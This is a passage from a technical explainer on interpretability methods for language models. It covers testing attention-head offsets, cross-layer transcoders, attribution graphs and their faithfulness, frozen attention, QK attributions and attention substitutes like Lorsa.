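They need to test this on other widths, because at least two simpler rules also give a peak at 54.

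| Line width | Six below the width | 90% of the width | Always 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 45 | 39 | 40.5 | No peak: the line is too short |
| 105 | 99 | 94.5 | 54 |
| 150 | 144 | 135 | 54 |

Before looking at any new text, the team write down the predicted peaks and a tolerance of two characters. With this tolerance, they can distinguish the first two rules at widths of 105 and 150, but not at 45. They also choose their measure, the average distance between the predicted and observed peaks over all the new widths.

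They then put the other 31 heads in the layer through the same procedure. Each head gets its own offset from the 60-character text, and the team measure how well that offset predicts its peaks at the new widths. They also decide in advance how to score a head without a clear peak. If $b$ of the other heads do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{32}$$

The smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031, when the chosen head ranks first. Ranking second gives 0.063, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The team should report the error in characters as well as the rank, because a head could rank first with an average error of 12 characters if its neighbours were even worse.

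The p-value is invalid if the team chose the head because it did best on the same data. One of the 32 heads always comes first, so a head chosen for coming first has a 100% chance of doing so, not 1/32. The team therefore chooses the head on one set of text and tests it on another. Even then, the rank shows only that the head differs consistently from its neighbours. It may differ simply because it attends to newlines at all, so the test also needs a tolerance and widths that separate the rival rules.

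A real mechanism can make the ranking harder to pass if several heads share it. Haiku's boundary heads tend to come in sets of about three. If all three were in one layer and worked equally reliably, any of them could easily rank third, which gives a p-value of 0.094. To avoid this, the team could decide beforehand to test the set as a group, or draw their comparison heads from layers where they don't expect the mechanism.

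Searching the whole model makes false positives more likely. If the team choose one head in each of 40 layers and none of them has the property, an average of 40/32, or 1.25, will still rank first out of 32 by luck. To keep the overall chance of a false positive below 5%, the team could require a p-value of 0.05/40, or 0.00125, for each head. If the p-values come only from rankings, each test needs at least 799 comparison heads.

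A head that passes is a good candidate for changing the head's own offset, an intervention missing from the Haiku study. If the team rotates the head's queries by the angle corresponding to five more characters, its attention peak should move by five characters. An equally large rotation in an unrelated plane should not move the peak. The line breaks might move by less than five characters, because other heads would still measure the original distance.

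## Replacing part of the model with an interpretable substitute

The tests described so far change one head or one activation and leave the rest of the network alone. But researchers first have to find a head worth testing, and they also want to know what later layers do with its output. Both tasks require tracing signals through the MLP layers, whose nonlinear steps are hard to analyze. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by replacing the MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute. Gurnee and colleagues used such a graph to find Haiku's boundary heads, so errors in the substitute could affect the main example of a geometric transform.

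### Training the substitute

A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output through a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports training transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and how easily people could interpret the features.

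Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell}W_{dec}^{k\to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

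JumpReLU keeps a number that exceeds a threshold and sets any other number to zero. Training minimizes the sum of the squared difference between $\hat y^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output and a penalty for active features.

The same feature often appears in many layers in a row, each copy strengthening the next. The cross-layer design lets one feature represent the whole series. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

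The team trained substitutes for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the figures for the largest ones:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's substitute uses more features for each token and still has nearly twice the error.

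### Running the model without its MLP layers

The simplest test is to replace the original MLP layers with the transcoder and run the resulting model, called the general replacement model, on new text. This test is demanding because errors accumulate. The features in layer 10 take as input a residual stream that already contains the errors of layers 1 to 9, and the transcoder was not trained on such streams.

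For the 18-layer model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The team excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly and tokens it predicted with more than 80% confidence, so easy cases couldn't raise the score. The team doesn't report this figure for Haiku.

Other choices of text give very different results. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% next-token agreement between the substitute and a 0.6-billion-parameter model, using 50 of the study's own prompts for each stage of its task. The paper found no circuit of a certain kind in that model and concludes that a poor substitute can't be the reason. That conclusion is too strong, because a substitute could agree on the next token for those prompts and still miss the circuit.

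### Exact on one prompt

Because a model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to it, Ameisen and colleagues build a second version for each prompt they study. This local replacement model differs from the general one in two ways. It holds attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took in the original model on that prompt, and it adds an error term at every layer and token position:

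$$\varepsilon = y - \hat y$$

For example, if the MLP layer's true output is (5, 2) and the transcoder predicts (4, 2.5), the error term is (1, −0.5). Adding it back gives (5, 2), so every later layer receives the same input as before and the final output matches the original.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports this exact match alongside the general model's 50% agreement, but the two numbers measure different things. The 50% could have been higher or lower, whereas the exact match is guaranteed because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. A transcoder that always predicted (0, 0) would explain nothing, yet with an error term of (5, 2) it would match just as exactly, so the exact match is no evidence about the mechanism.

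Ameisen and colleagues give an example close to this extreme. They disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused it. On the scrambled tokens, almost all the nodes in the graph were error terms, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

### Building the graph

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds, so the effects on a feature simply add up. Suppose a feature receives input from two earlier features and an error term:

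| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature B | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.4 |

The total is 1.8. If the feature's threshold is 1, it is active, and the table accounts for its whole input.

Attention heads are not nodes in this graph, but they affect the edges. If a head carries a feature from position $j$ to position $i$, the weight of that path is, leaving out normalisation,

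$$w=A_{ij}\;e^{\top}W_OW_V\,d$$

where $d$ is the direction the source feature writes, $e$ is the direction the target feature reads, and $A_{ij}$ is the fixed attention weight. The full weight of an edge is the sum over all such paths, including the one that stays at the same position and passes through no head. A head's OV transform therefore enters the graph as a factor in many edges. The QK circuit doesn't enter it at all, since the attention weights are fixed.

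Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The team remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Then they group similar features by hand. One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The simplified graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying each word's first letter, and from there to features for saying "DAG".

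### How much of the influence passes through features

Two scores measure how far a graph depends on error terms. To calculate them, the team ignore the signs of the edges and rescale the inputs of each node so that they sum to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence along all paths of any length is

$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\dots=(I-N)^{-1}-I$$

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes through features, rather than starting at an error term. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from features or tokens, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output.

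Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets half its input from a token and half from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so the score is

$$\frac{1\times0.8+0.8\times0.5}{1+0.8}\approx0.67$$

Completeness gives credit for the last step even when the chain breaks further back, so it is usually the higher of the two.

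*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses both scores to check a faster way of grouping features. The method starts from an attribution graph for a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin". It then runs short sentences about Texas, Dallas and capitals through the model, and groups features by the words they respond to. The selected features score 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness when all omitted features count as errors.

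| Graph | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoder, one prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Same prompt, one transcoder per layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-2B, whole graphs | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B, features selected by probe prompting | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The Gemma figures come from only five short factual prompts, without any interventions on the model. They also can't show whether the groups make sense, because the scores depend on which features are kept and barely on how they are grouped. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. All these numbers depend on the prompts and the size of the transcoder, so they can't be used to rank the models.

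A high score also doesn't show that the features interact as they do in the original model. Both scores use only the substitute's edges, so they rise if the transcoder uses a wrong route that needs no error terms.

### Disturbing both models

A better test of mechanism is to compare how the substitute and the original respond to the same change. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement model in the same way, with attention patterns fixed in both, and measured the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 leaves at least 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the squared change unexplained, which is consistent with the measured error. The discrepancies grew a lot over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger transcoders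 matched the direction of the changes slightly less well, even though they reconstruct the original activations better.

The team also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graphs. The graphs are therefore fairly good at predicting which features influence which others, but much less reliable at predicting the exact effect many layers later.

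Part of this agreement comes from the procedure. With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a fixed linear quantity, so the experiment will almost always confirm it. Only the indirect effects could differ from the prediction. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, so the useful check is whether C weakens too.

A feature can be relevant even if removing it has no effect. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing one feature at a time from a cross-layer transcoder usually changes nothing, because other features make up for it. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when removed alone.

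### The right output from a different computation

It isn't obvious how a substitute could match every layer's output and still compute it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example from Anthropic. The original network returns the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on varied inputs, it learned almost exactly these pieces. He then made one input, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that responds to this input and produces the whole answer at once. The original has no such memorized answer, but the transcoder learns one because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature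 than for three.

A simplified version with three inputs, none of them negative, shows what can go wrong. The original should then return its input unchanged. The substitute has three features that each write to one output,

$$f_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-x_3),\quad f_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1-x_3),\quad f_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_1-x_2)$$

and a memorised feature, $g=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, that writes equally to all three outputs.

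| Input | Original | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If the training data contain only inputs like those in the first two rows, the substitute matches the original exactly and never needs more than one feature. The third row shows that a small disturbance breaks this match. Each output of the original depends on one input, but near (1, 1, 1) every output of the substitute depends on all three.

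Olah therefore proposes training transcoders to match the original's Jacobian, the matrix that gives how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy network, matching the Jacobian removed the memorised feature, though some of the other features remained slightly rotated. He calls the note very preliminary and doubts that a transcoder should perfectly match the Jacobian of a real MLP layer, because neurons there contribute to several features at once, which blurs the Jacobian.

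### Skipping a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates a further problem with cross-layer transcoders, using a two-layer network whose mechanism is known. The network has four inputs, $a$ to $d$, and outputs "true" if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first layer checks the two pairs, and a neuron in the second layer combines the results.

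A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table of input combinations and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. Its graph therefore has two one-step routes, one from the inputs to the intermediate results and one from the inputs to the answer. In the original model, the answer depends on the intermediate results, and blocking them destroys the answer. Transcoders trained separately on each layer did find the second step.

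The penalty on active features encourages this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues join all of a feature's output vectors into one and penalize its length. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of √4, or 2. Four separate features that each write one of those vectors have lengths adding up to 4. The penalty is therefore lower when the model computes something early and writes it to every layer than when it computes it in steps.

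There are signs of the same bias in language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders trained under matched conditions had similar numbers throughout. The two kinds also led to different accounts of how Gemma-2-2B completes a standard software licence with the word "sell". With separate transcoders, the graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and weakening these changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no such features and looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true mechanism, but the effect of weakening the verb-list features favours the account that includes them.

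Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off. In one of their examples, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers when each layer has its own transcoder. The simpler cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, so it is wrong if the exchange also happens in the original model.

### A test on a known circuit

Goodfire tried the method on a mechanism that researchers had already partly worked out, since nobody knows the full mechanism in a large model. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that make years after the given one more likely and earlier years less likely.

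Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which matched the original model's next token 59% of the time. They built a graph for the 1711 sentence, chose the most influential features in the graph, and measured how each one affected the possible answers for about 100 starting years.

Many features were clearly about larger numbers, and some resembled the known neurons. But the feature with the largest effect on the answer "18" favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would also support 62 after 90. Another feature had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. One fairly influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire describe the picture as less clean than the earlier one, with some features that look like special-case lookups.

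The transcoder could still be faithful despite these differences. Goodfire selected features with a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many. Goodfire also measured each feature's effect in isolation, by adding up everything it writes to later layers. The test covers one task in one small model and examines the part of the circuit in the MLP layers, so it provides little evidence about whether a transcoder would preserve an attention head's geometry.

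### Features that belong to the network

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 openly available Gemma, Qwen and Llama transcoders for features whose reading and writing directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. These "neuron features" are a minority of the dictionary but account for about half of all feature activity in late layers.

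The neuron features also seem to be the most faithful part of the transcoder. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real MLP layer's. (For comparison, the two Jacobians at (1, 1, 1) in the three-input example have a cosine similarity of 0.58.) The neuron features alone reached the same 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

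Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders on this layer from different random starting points. Most of the features the two shared were neuron features. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other. The language model was the same in both runs, so the differences come from the method.

This result could understate how well the transcoders agree on features that lie along a curve. The matching test required a cosine above 0.7 for both directions. In the earlier example with counts on three circles, two points 10 characters apart have a cosine of 0.63. If one transcoder placed features at counts of 20, 40 and 60 and another at 30, 50 and 70, none of them would match, even though both transcoders described the same curve. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they didn't study whether the unmatched features have this kind of continuous structure.

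When they studied line-breaking in Gemma 3 4B, they found eight features in layer 20 with clear peaks at particular positions in a line, and seven of them followed the response of a single neuron. In that model, the division of the count into ranges therefore comes at least partly from the network itself rather than from the transcoder. Their results on addition in Llama-3.1-8B support a similar conclusion. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons organised by periodic patterns, and removing the contributions of the matching transcoder features lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

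Ameisen and colleagues found that raw neurons were clearly worse than transcoders as a substitute. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. But after they trained one linear correction to the output of the most active neurons, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, even though the neurons still reconstructed the MLP output less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct evidently has little effect on the next token. Transcoders are still better for narrow concepts, such as particular two-word phrases, which almost no single neuron represents. The comparison covers dense models of up to 27 billion parameters and mostly single-layer transcoders. A first look at two cross-layer transcoders suggests that features that write to many layers resemble neurons less.

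### What happens to a rotation

Olah separates faithfulness from simplicity, and treats splitting a smooth curve into many features as a problem of simplicity. Gurnee and colleagues call this problem a complexity tax. For an OV circuit, the split does little harm in itself because the circuit's map is linear. If the map rotates the whole curve by 30 degrees within a plane, it also rotates each feature's direction in that plane by 30 degrees.

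The graph doesn't record these directions, however, and each edge holds only a single number. Suppose a feature writes along (1, 0) and a later feature reads along (1, 0). A head that halves every vector gives the edge between them a weight of 0.5. A head that rotates by 60 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.87), which also gives 0.5. A second feature that reads along (0, 1) would distinguish the two heads, with a weight of 0 for the first and 0.87 for the second. In practice, inspecting the head's matrices directly is easier.

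The two descriptions can look very different, as they do for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly on circles, and proposed that the models add by combining rotations, as on a clock face. Ameisen and colleagues describe addition in Haiku through features such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". They consider the two descriptions compatible views of similar computations, and don't claim that their features are the simplest possible. Goodfire suggest studying what happens to such circular representations when a sparse substitute replaces part of the model.

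A wrong path through an MLP layer is more serious than a divided curve, because it can change what a head appears to do. Suppose a head writes +2 along some direction, and a later MLP layer reads this and writes −3 along the same direction. The head's total effect is −1. If the transcoder attributes the −3 to another feature active on the same tokens, the sum is still −1 and the output is still correct, but the head appears to have an effect of +2. The same happens if the transcoder misses the −3 altogether, because it then becomes an error term, and error terms have no inputs in the graph. Removing the head from the original model and letting the later MLP layer respond would raise the signal by 1, but the graph implies that it would fall by 2.

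### Hypotheses to test in the original

Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs to suggest specific mechanisms, which they then test by intervening on the original model. A transcoder can be unfaithful in many places and still be useful if it leads researchers to claims that pass such tests.

Their work on addition shows the procedure. For the problem 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku's answer changed from 95 to 98. The size was still about right, but the last digit was now that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the answer was 91. The results support the separation between last digit and approximate size, but not a precise account of how the last digit is computed.

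The team admit that their interventions are coarse. They usually change whole groups of features, choose the range of layers where the effect is largest, and often have to push features well below zero to change the answer. A stricter approach is to state in advance what would count against a claim. According to *Probe Prompting*, Hanna and Ameisen did this in a 2026 study of whether models plan rhymes. They required that features for the planned word be active before the model produces it, and that these features causally affect which word it produces.

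Testing hypotheses in the original model protects against false claims but not against omissions, because nobody tests a mechanism that is missing from the graph. Omissions are the main risk for the rotation in Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues used a graph to choose a boundary head, but they measured the twist with the head's own matrices, which the transcoder doesn't change. If a faulty transcoder had led them to choose the wrong head, the twist would probably not have appeared. But a faulty transcoder could also have hidden other heads that help to compare the counts, and measurements on the heads they found would not reveal the omission.

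## What freezing attention hides and how to recover it

An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it leaves out every effect that works by changing where a head attends, including any rotation in a QK circuit. These effects are missing even if the graph's transcoder reproduces the MLP layers perfectly. Researchers have developed several ways to recover them.

### Why researchers freeze attention

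An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so the effect of a feature on one side depends on the features on the other. For example, raising the strength of a query feature by 1 adds 3 to the score if the key feature has a strength of 3, but adds 5 if it has a strength of 5, so no single edge weight can describe the query feature's effect. The softmax also makes positions depend on each other, because a higher attention weight on one position means lower weights on the others.

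If we treat the attention weights as constants, a head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads, and the effects of different features add up. Normalisation divides a vector by a number that depends on the whole vector, so we have to freeze that number too. Suppose a layer divides (3, 4) by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). If we set the first number to 0, the length falls to 4 and the result is (0, 1). With the divisor frozen at 5, the result is (0, 0.8), so we miss the second number's rise from 0.8 to 1.

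*DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to diffusion models, freezes only the divisor in the normalisation. It recomputes the average that each layer subtracts, since that step is already linear. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the frozen model as locally linear around one input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that the direct effects in a graph built from such a model are exact but leave out how features influence attention patterns.

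### Changed values and changed weights

We can write down exactly what is missing. Let $u_j = W_OW_Vx_j$ be what a head would write if it attended only to position $j$. If an intervention changes $u_j$ to $u'_j$ and the attention weights from $A_{ij}$ to $A'_{ij}$, the head's output changes by

$$\Delta h_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,(u'_j-u_j)+\sum_j (A'_{ij}-A_{ij})\,u'_j$$

The first term comes from changed values and the second from changed attention. Freezing attention sets every $A'_{ij}-A_{ij}$ to zero, which removes the second term.

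Suppose a head can attend to a newline or to one other position, whose value vector is zero. The newline has a score of 2 and the other position a score of 0, so the newline gets 0.88 of the attention. If the newline's score falls to 0, it gets 0.50. The table gives the change in the head's output as a multiple of the newline's original value vector, $u_j$.

| What changes | True change | Change with attention frozen |
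|---|---|---|
| Newline's score falls from 2 to 0 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Newline's value vector grows by 20% | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Both | −0.28 | +0.18 |

In the first row, the head conveys information only through where it attends, so the frozen account predicts no change. In the last row, the frozen account predicts a change in the wrong direction.

Researchers can measure the missing term by making the same intervention twice in the original model, once with attention free to respond and once with it frozen. The difference between the results is the effect of changed attention. Few validation experiments make this comparison. For example, Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both their substitute and the original model when they compared them, so the agreement they found doesn't cover this term.

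### Why a QK rotation disappears

In Haiku's boundary heads, the query contains the current character count and the key contains the line width. The count changes the attention weight on the newline but not what the head copies from it, so the count's whole effect on the head's output is in the second term.

With attention frozen, we could rotate the head's queries by any angle without changing its output. The width features at the newline can still have edges that pass through the head, but the count features have none that pass through its queries. The count features can reach the output by other routes, which is why they appeared in the graph of the aluminum passage. Freezing attention affects a rotation in an OV circuit much less, because that rotation changes the first term and therefore the edge weights.

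The evidence for the twist still stands because it comes from the head's weights. But a frozen graph can't show that the twist affects the output, and an experiment that froze attention would find no effect even if it did.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Gurnee and colleagues had identified the features behind the attention with QK attributions, a method that Anthropic had published a few months earlier. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that the score is linear in the query side and linear in the key side. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, which express each stream vector as a sum of feature directions $v_f$ with activations $a_f$, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the score gives

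$$s_{ij}=\sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\;v_f^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,v_g+\text{terms with the constant or the error}$$

Each term comes from a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. The terms add up exactly to the score, and researchers can rank them by size.

One of the team's prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". The table uses invented numbers to show the kind of pattern they found for attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue".

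| Query feature | Key feature: token after "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.2 | 2.0 |

If the head compared the two tokens along a single direction, each row of the table would be a multiple of the other. With 3 and 2 on the diagonal, the other two entries would have to multiply to 6. They are close to zero, so the head makes at least two separate comparisons and adds the results.

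We can read a twist from the same kind of table. If the rows are Haiku's count features and the columns are its width features, both in order of size, a head that matches equal lengths would have its largest entries on the diagonal, while an offset would move them to one side. The strongest pair in the Haiku study is consistent with an offset, but the ranges of its count and width features overlap so much that the team still needed the curves to measure the offset.

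### Finding the head behind an edge

QK attributions explain why a head attends to a particular position, but researchers also need to know which head to examine. An edge in a transcoder graph adds up all the routes between two features, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. In GPT-2 Small, a signal can pass through any of a layer's 12 heads or skip them all. That gives 13 routes across one layer, 2,197 across three and about 138 billion across ten.

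Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one. They can then calculate each head's share of an edge, which they call its head loading:

$$a_s\,a_t\;\big(v_t^{\top}W_OW_V\,v_s\big)\,A_{ts}$$

Here $s$ is the source feature and $t$ the target feature, and $A_{ts}$ is the attention from the target's position to the source's.

The method requires a trained autoencoder for every layer. It also loses the main advantage of transcoders, because the edges pass through the original MLP layers, which aren't linear. The team therefore use gradients, which may describe the model only very close to the prompt. They had also tried substitutes for the attention layers, but errors accumulated across layers until error terms dominated the graphs.

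### Four cases from Haiku

The clearest example of a signal that depends on where heads attend is how Haiku answers questions about the colour of a banana. It answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" feed into the features behind the answer, and differences in the features don't explain why the answers differ. But different heads carry the edges. One set, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set, which they call discordance heads, does so when they don't.

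To test this, they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones.

The two sets also differ geometrically. The eigenvalues of $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ are mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. The discordance heads therefore resemble the head that attends from a country to foreign cities, whose QK circuit also has a sign reversal. This evidence doesn't depend on the autoencoders, because the eigenvalues come from the weights alone.

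In the second case, Haiku reads about "Aunt Sally" and later completes "Aunt" with "Sally". The team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the "Sally" token, but only where it entered the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings, about 3–10% of all heads. Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This directly tests the second term, because the information that the heads could copy from "Sally" was unchanged. When the team also froze the attention of all other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that later heads otherwise make up for the loss.

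In the third case, the French prompt for the opposite of "petit", weakening "opposite" features on the query side made Haiku predict words close to "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". In the fourth, a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, heads attend to the option with "correct answer" features. Moving these features to another option supported this account. But the team couldn't work out how Haiku recognises the correct answer, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

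These experiments change the attention and check the output, so they are stronger evidence about QK circuits than a list of feature pairs is. But they are case studies of a few prompts, so they don't show how often the method would succeed on randomly chosen prompts.

### Competition and position

A position's attention weight depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. A score of 2 gets a weight of 0.88 if the only other position scores 0, but 0.12 if it scores 4. Explaining why a head attends to one position may therefore require explaining why it doesn't attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the negative contributions, but they have to find the important ones by hand. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already found that a few strongly negative terms help determine when a head doesn't fire.

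Rotary position embeddings cause a further difficulty for anyone who studies rotations. Many current models use them to represent the distance between tokens. The model turns each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score becomes

$$s_{ij}=(W_Qx_i)^{\top}R_{j-i}\,(W_Kx_j)$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Suppose it turns one plane by 10 degrees per token. Two vectors that match perfectly with no distance between them match at 0.87 when they are three tokens apart and at 0 when they are nine apart. The same pair of features therefore contributes differently at different distances. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for attention without this complication, though they expect the basic idea to carry over to all the common designs they know of.

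In line-breaking, the previous newline gets further away as the current line fills up, so the rotation from position and the character count increase together and could be mistaken for each other. Comparing lines with the same number of characters but different numbers of tokens could separate them. Real models use many planes that turn at different speeds, and a twist in a slow plane would hardly be affected by the rotation from position.

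### Anthropic's substitutes for attention

QK attributions keep the original heads, but a single head may not be a natural unit. One behaviour can be spread over several heads, each of which takes part in several behaviours. Researchers call this attention superposition. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports Anthropic's preliminary attempts to separate the behaviours.

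They first trained a substitute layer with many more heads to reproduce an attention layer's output, with a penalty that favours low-rank heads. Some of its heads were interpretable, including some that seemed to do induction. But the results were messy, and they couldn't resolve the problems with training.

They then trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Each feature moves between positions according to its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. This is fairly good evidence for attention superposition. It also means a transform in one head may be only part of a mechanism. However, these transcoders take the attention patterns from the original model,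 so they can't explain how the patterns arise.

A third attempt, QK diagonalization, does address attention patterns. It learns separate features for queries and keys and lets each query feature interact with only one key feature. The team checked it by comparing the reconstructed patterns with the originals. With one direction per feature, they struggled to get the error low enough without using too many features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't help.

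They suspect that single directions may not be enough, and the arithmetic of rotations gives one reason. If a query and a key lie at angles $\theta_q$ and $\theta_k$ on a circle, a head that matches them with an offset $\phi$ computes

$$\cos(\theta_q-\theta_k-\phi)=\cos(\theta_q-\phi)\cos\theta_k+\sin(\theta_q-\phi)\sin\theta_k$$

This is a sum of two products, so no single pair of directions can reproduce it.

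### Lorsa and complete replacement models

Researchers at Fudan University got further with a wide substitute layer. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call their method low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa head reads one direction $w_v$ and writes one direction $w_o$. Its activation at position $i$ is a single number,

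$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,(w_v\cdot x_j)$$

and it writes $z_i w_o$. Only the heads with the largest activations write anything at a given token.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Original parameters per layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
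| Lorsa parameters per layer | 18 million | 512 million |

Their results on addition show how these heads divide up a task. For "36+62=" in Llama, three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8, so 36 is the only number to which all three respond.

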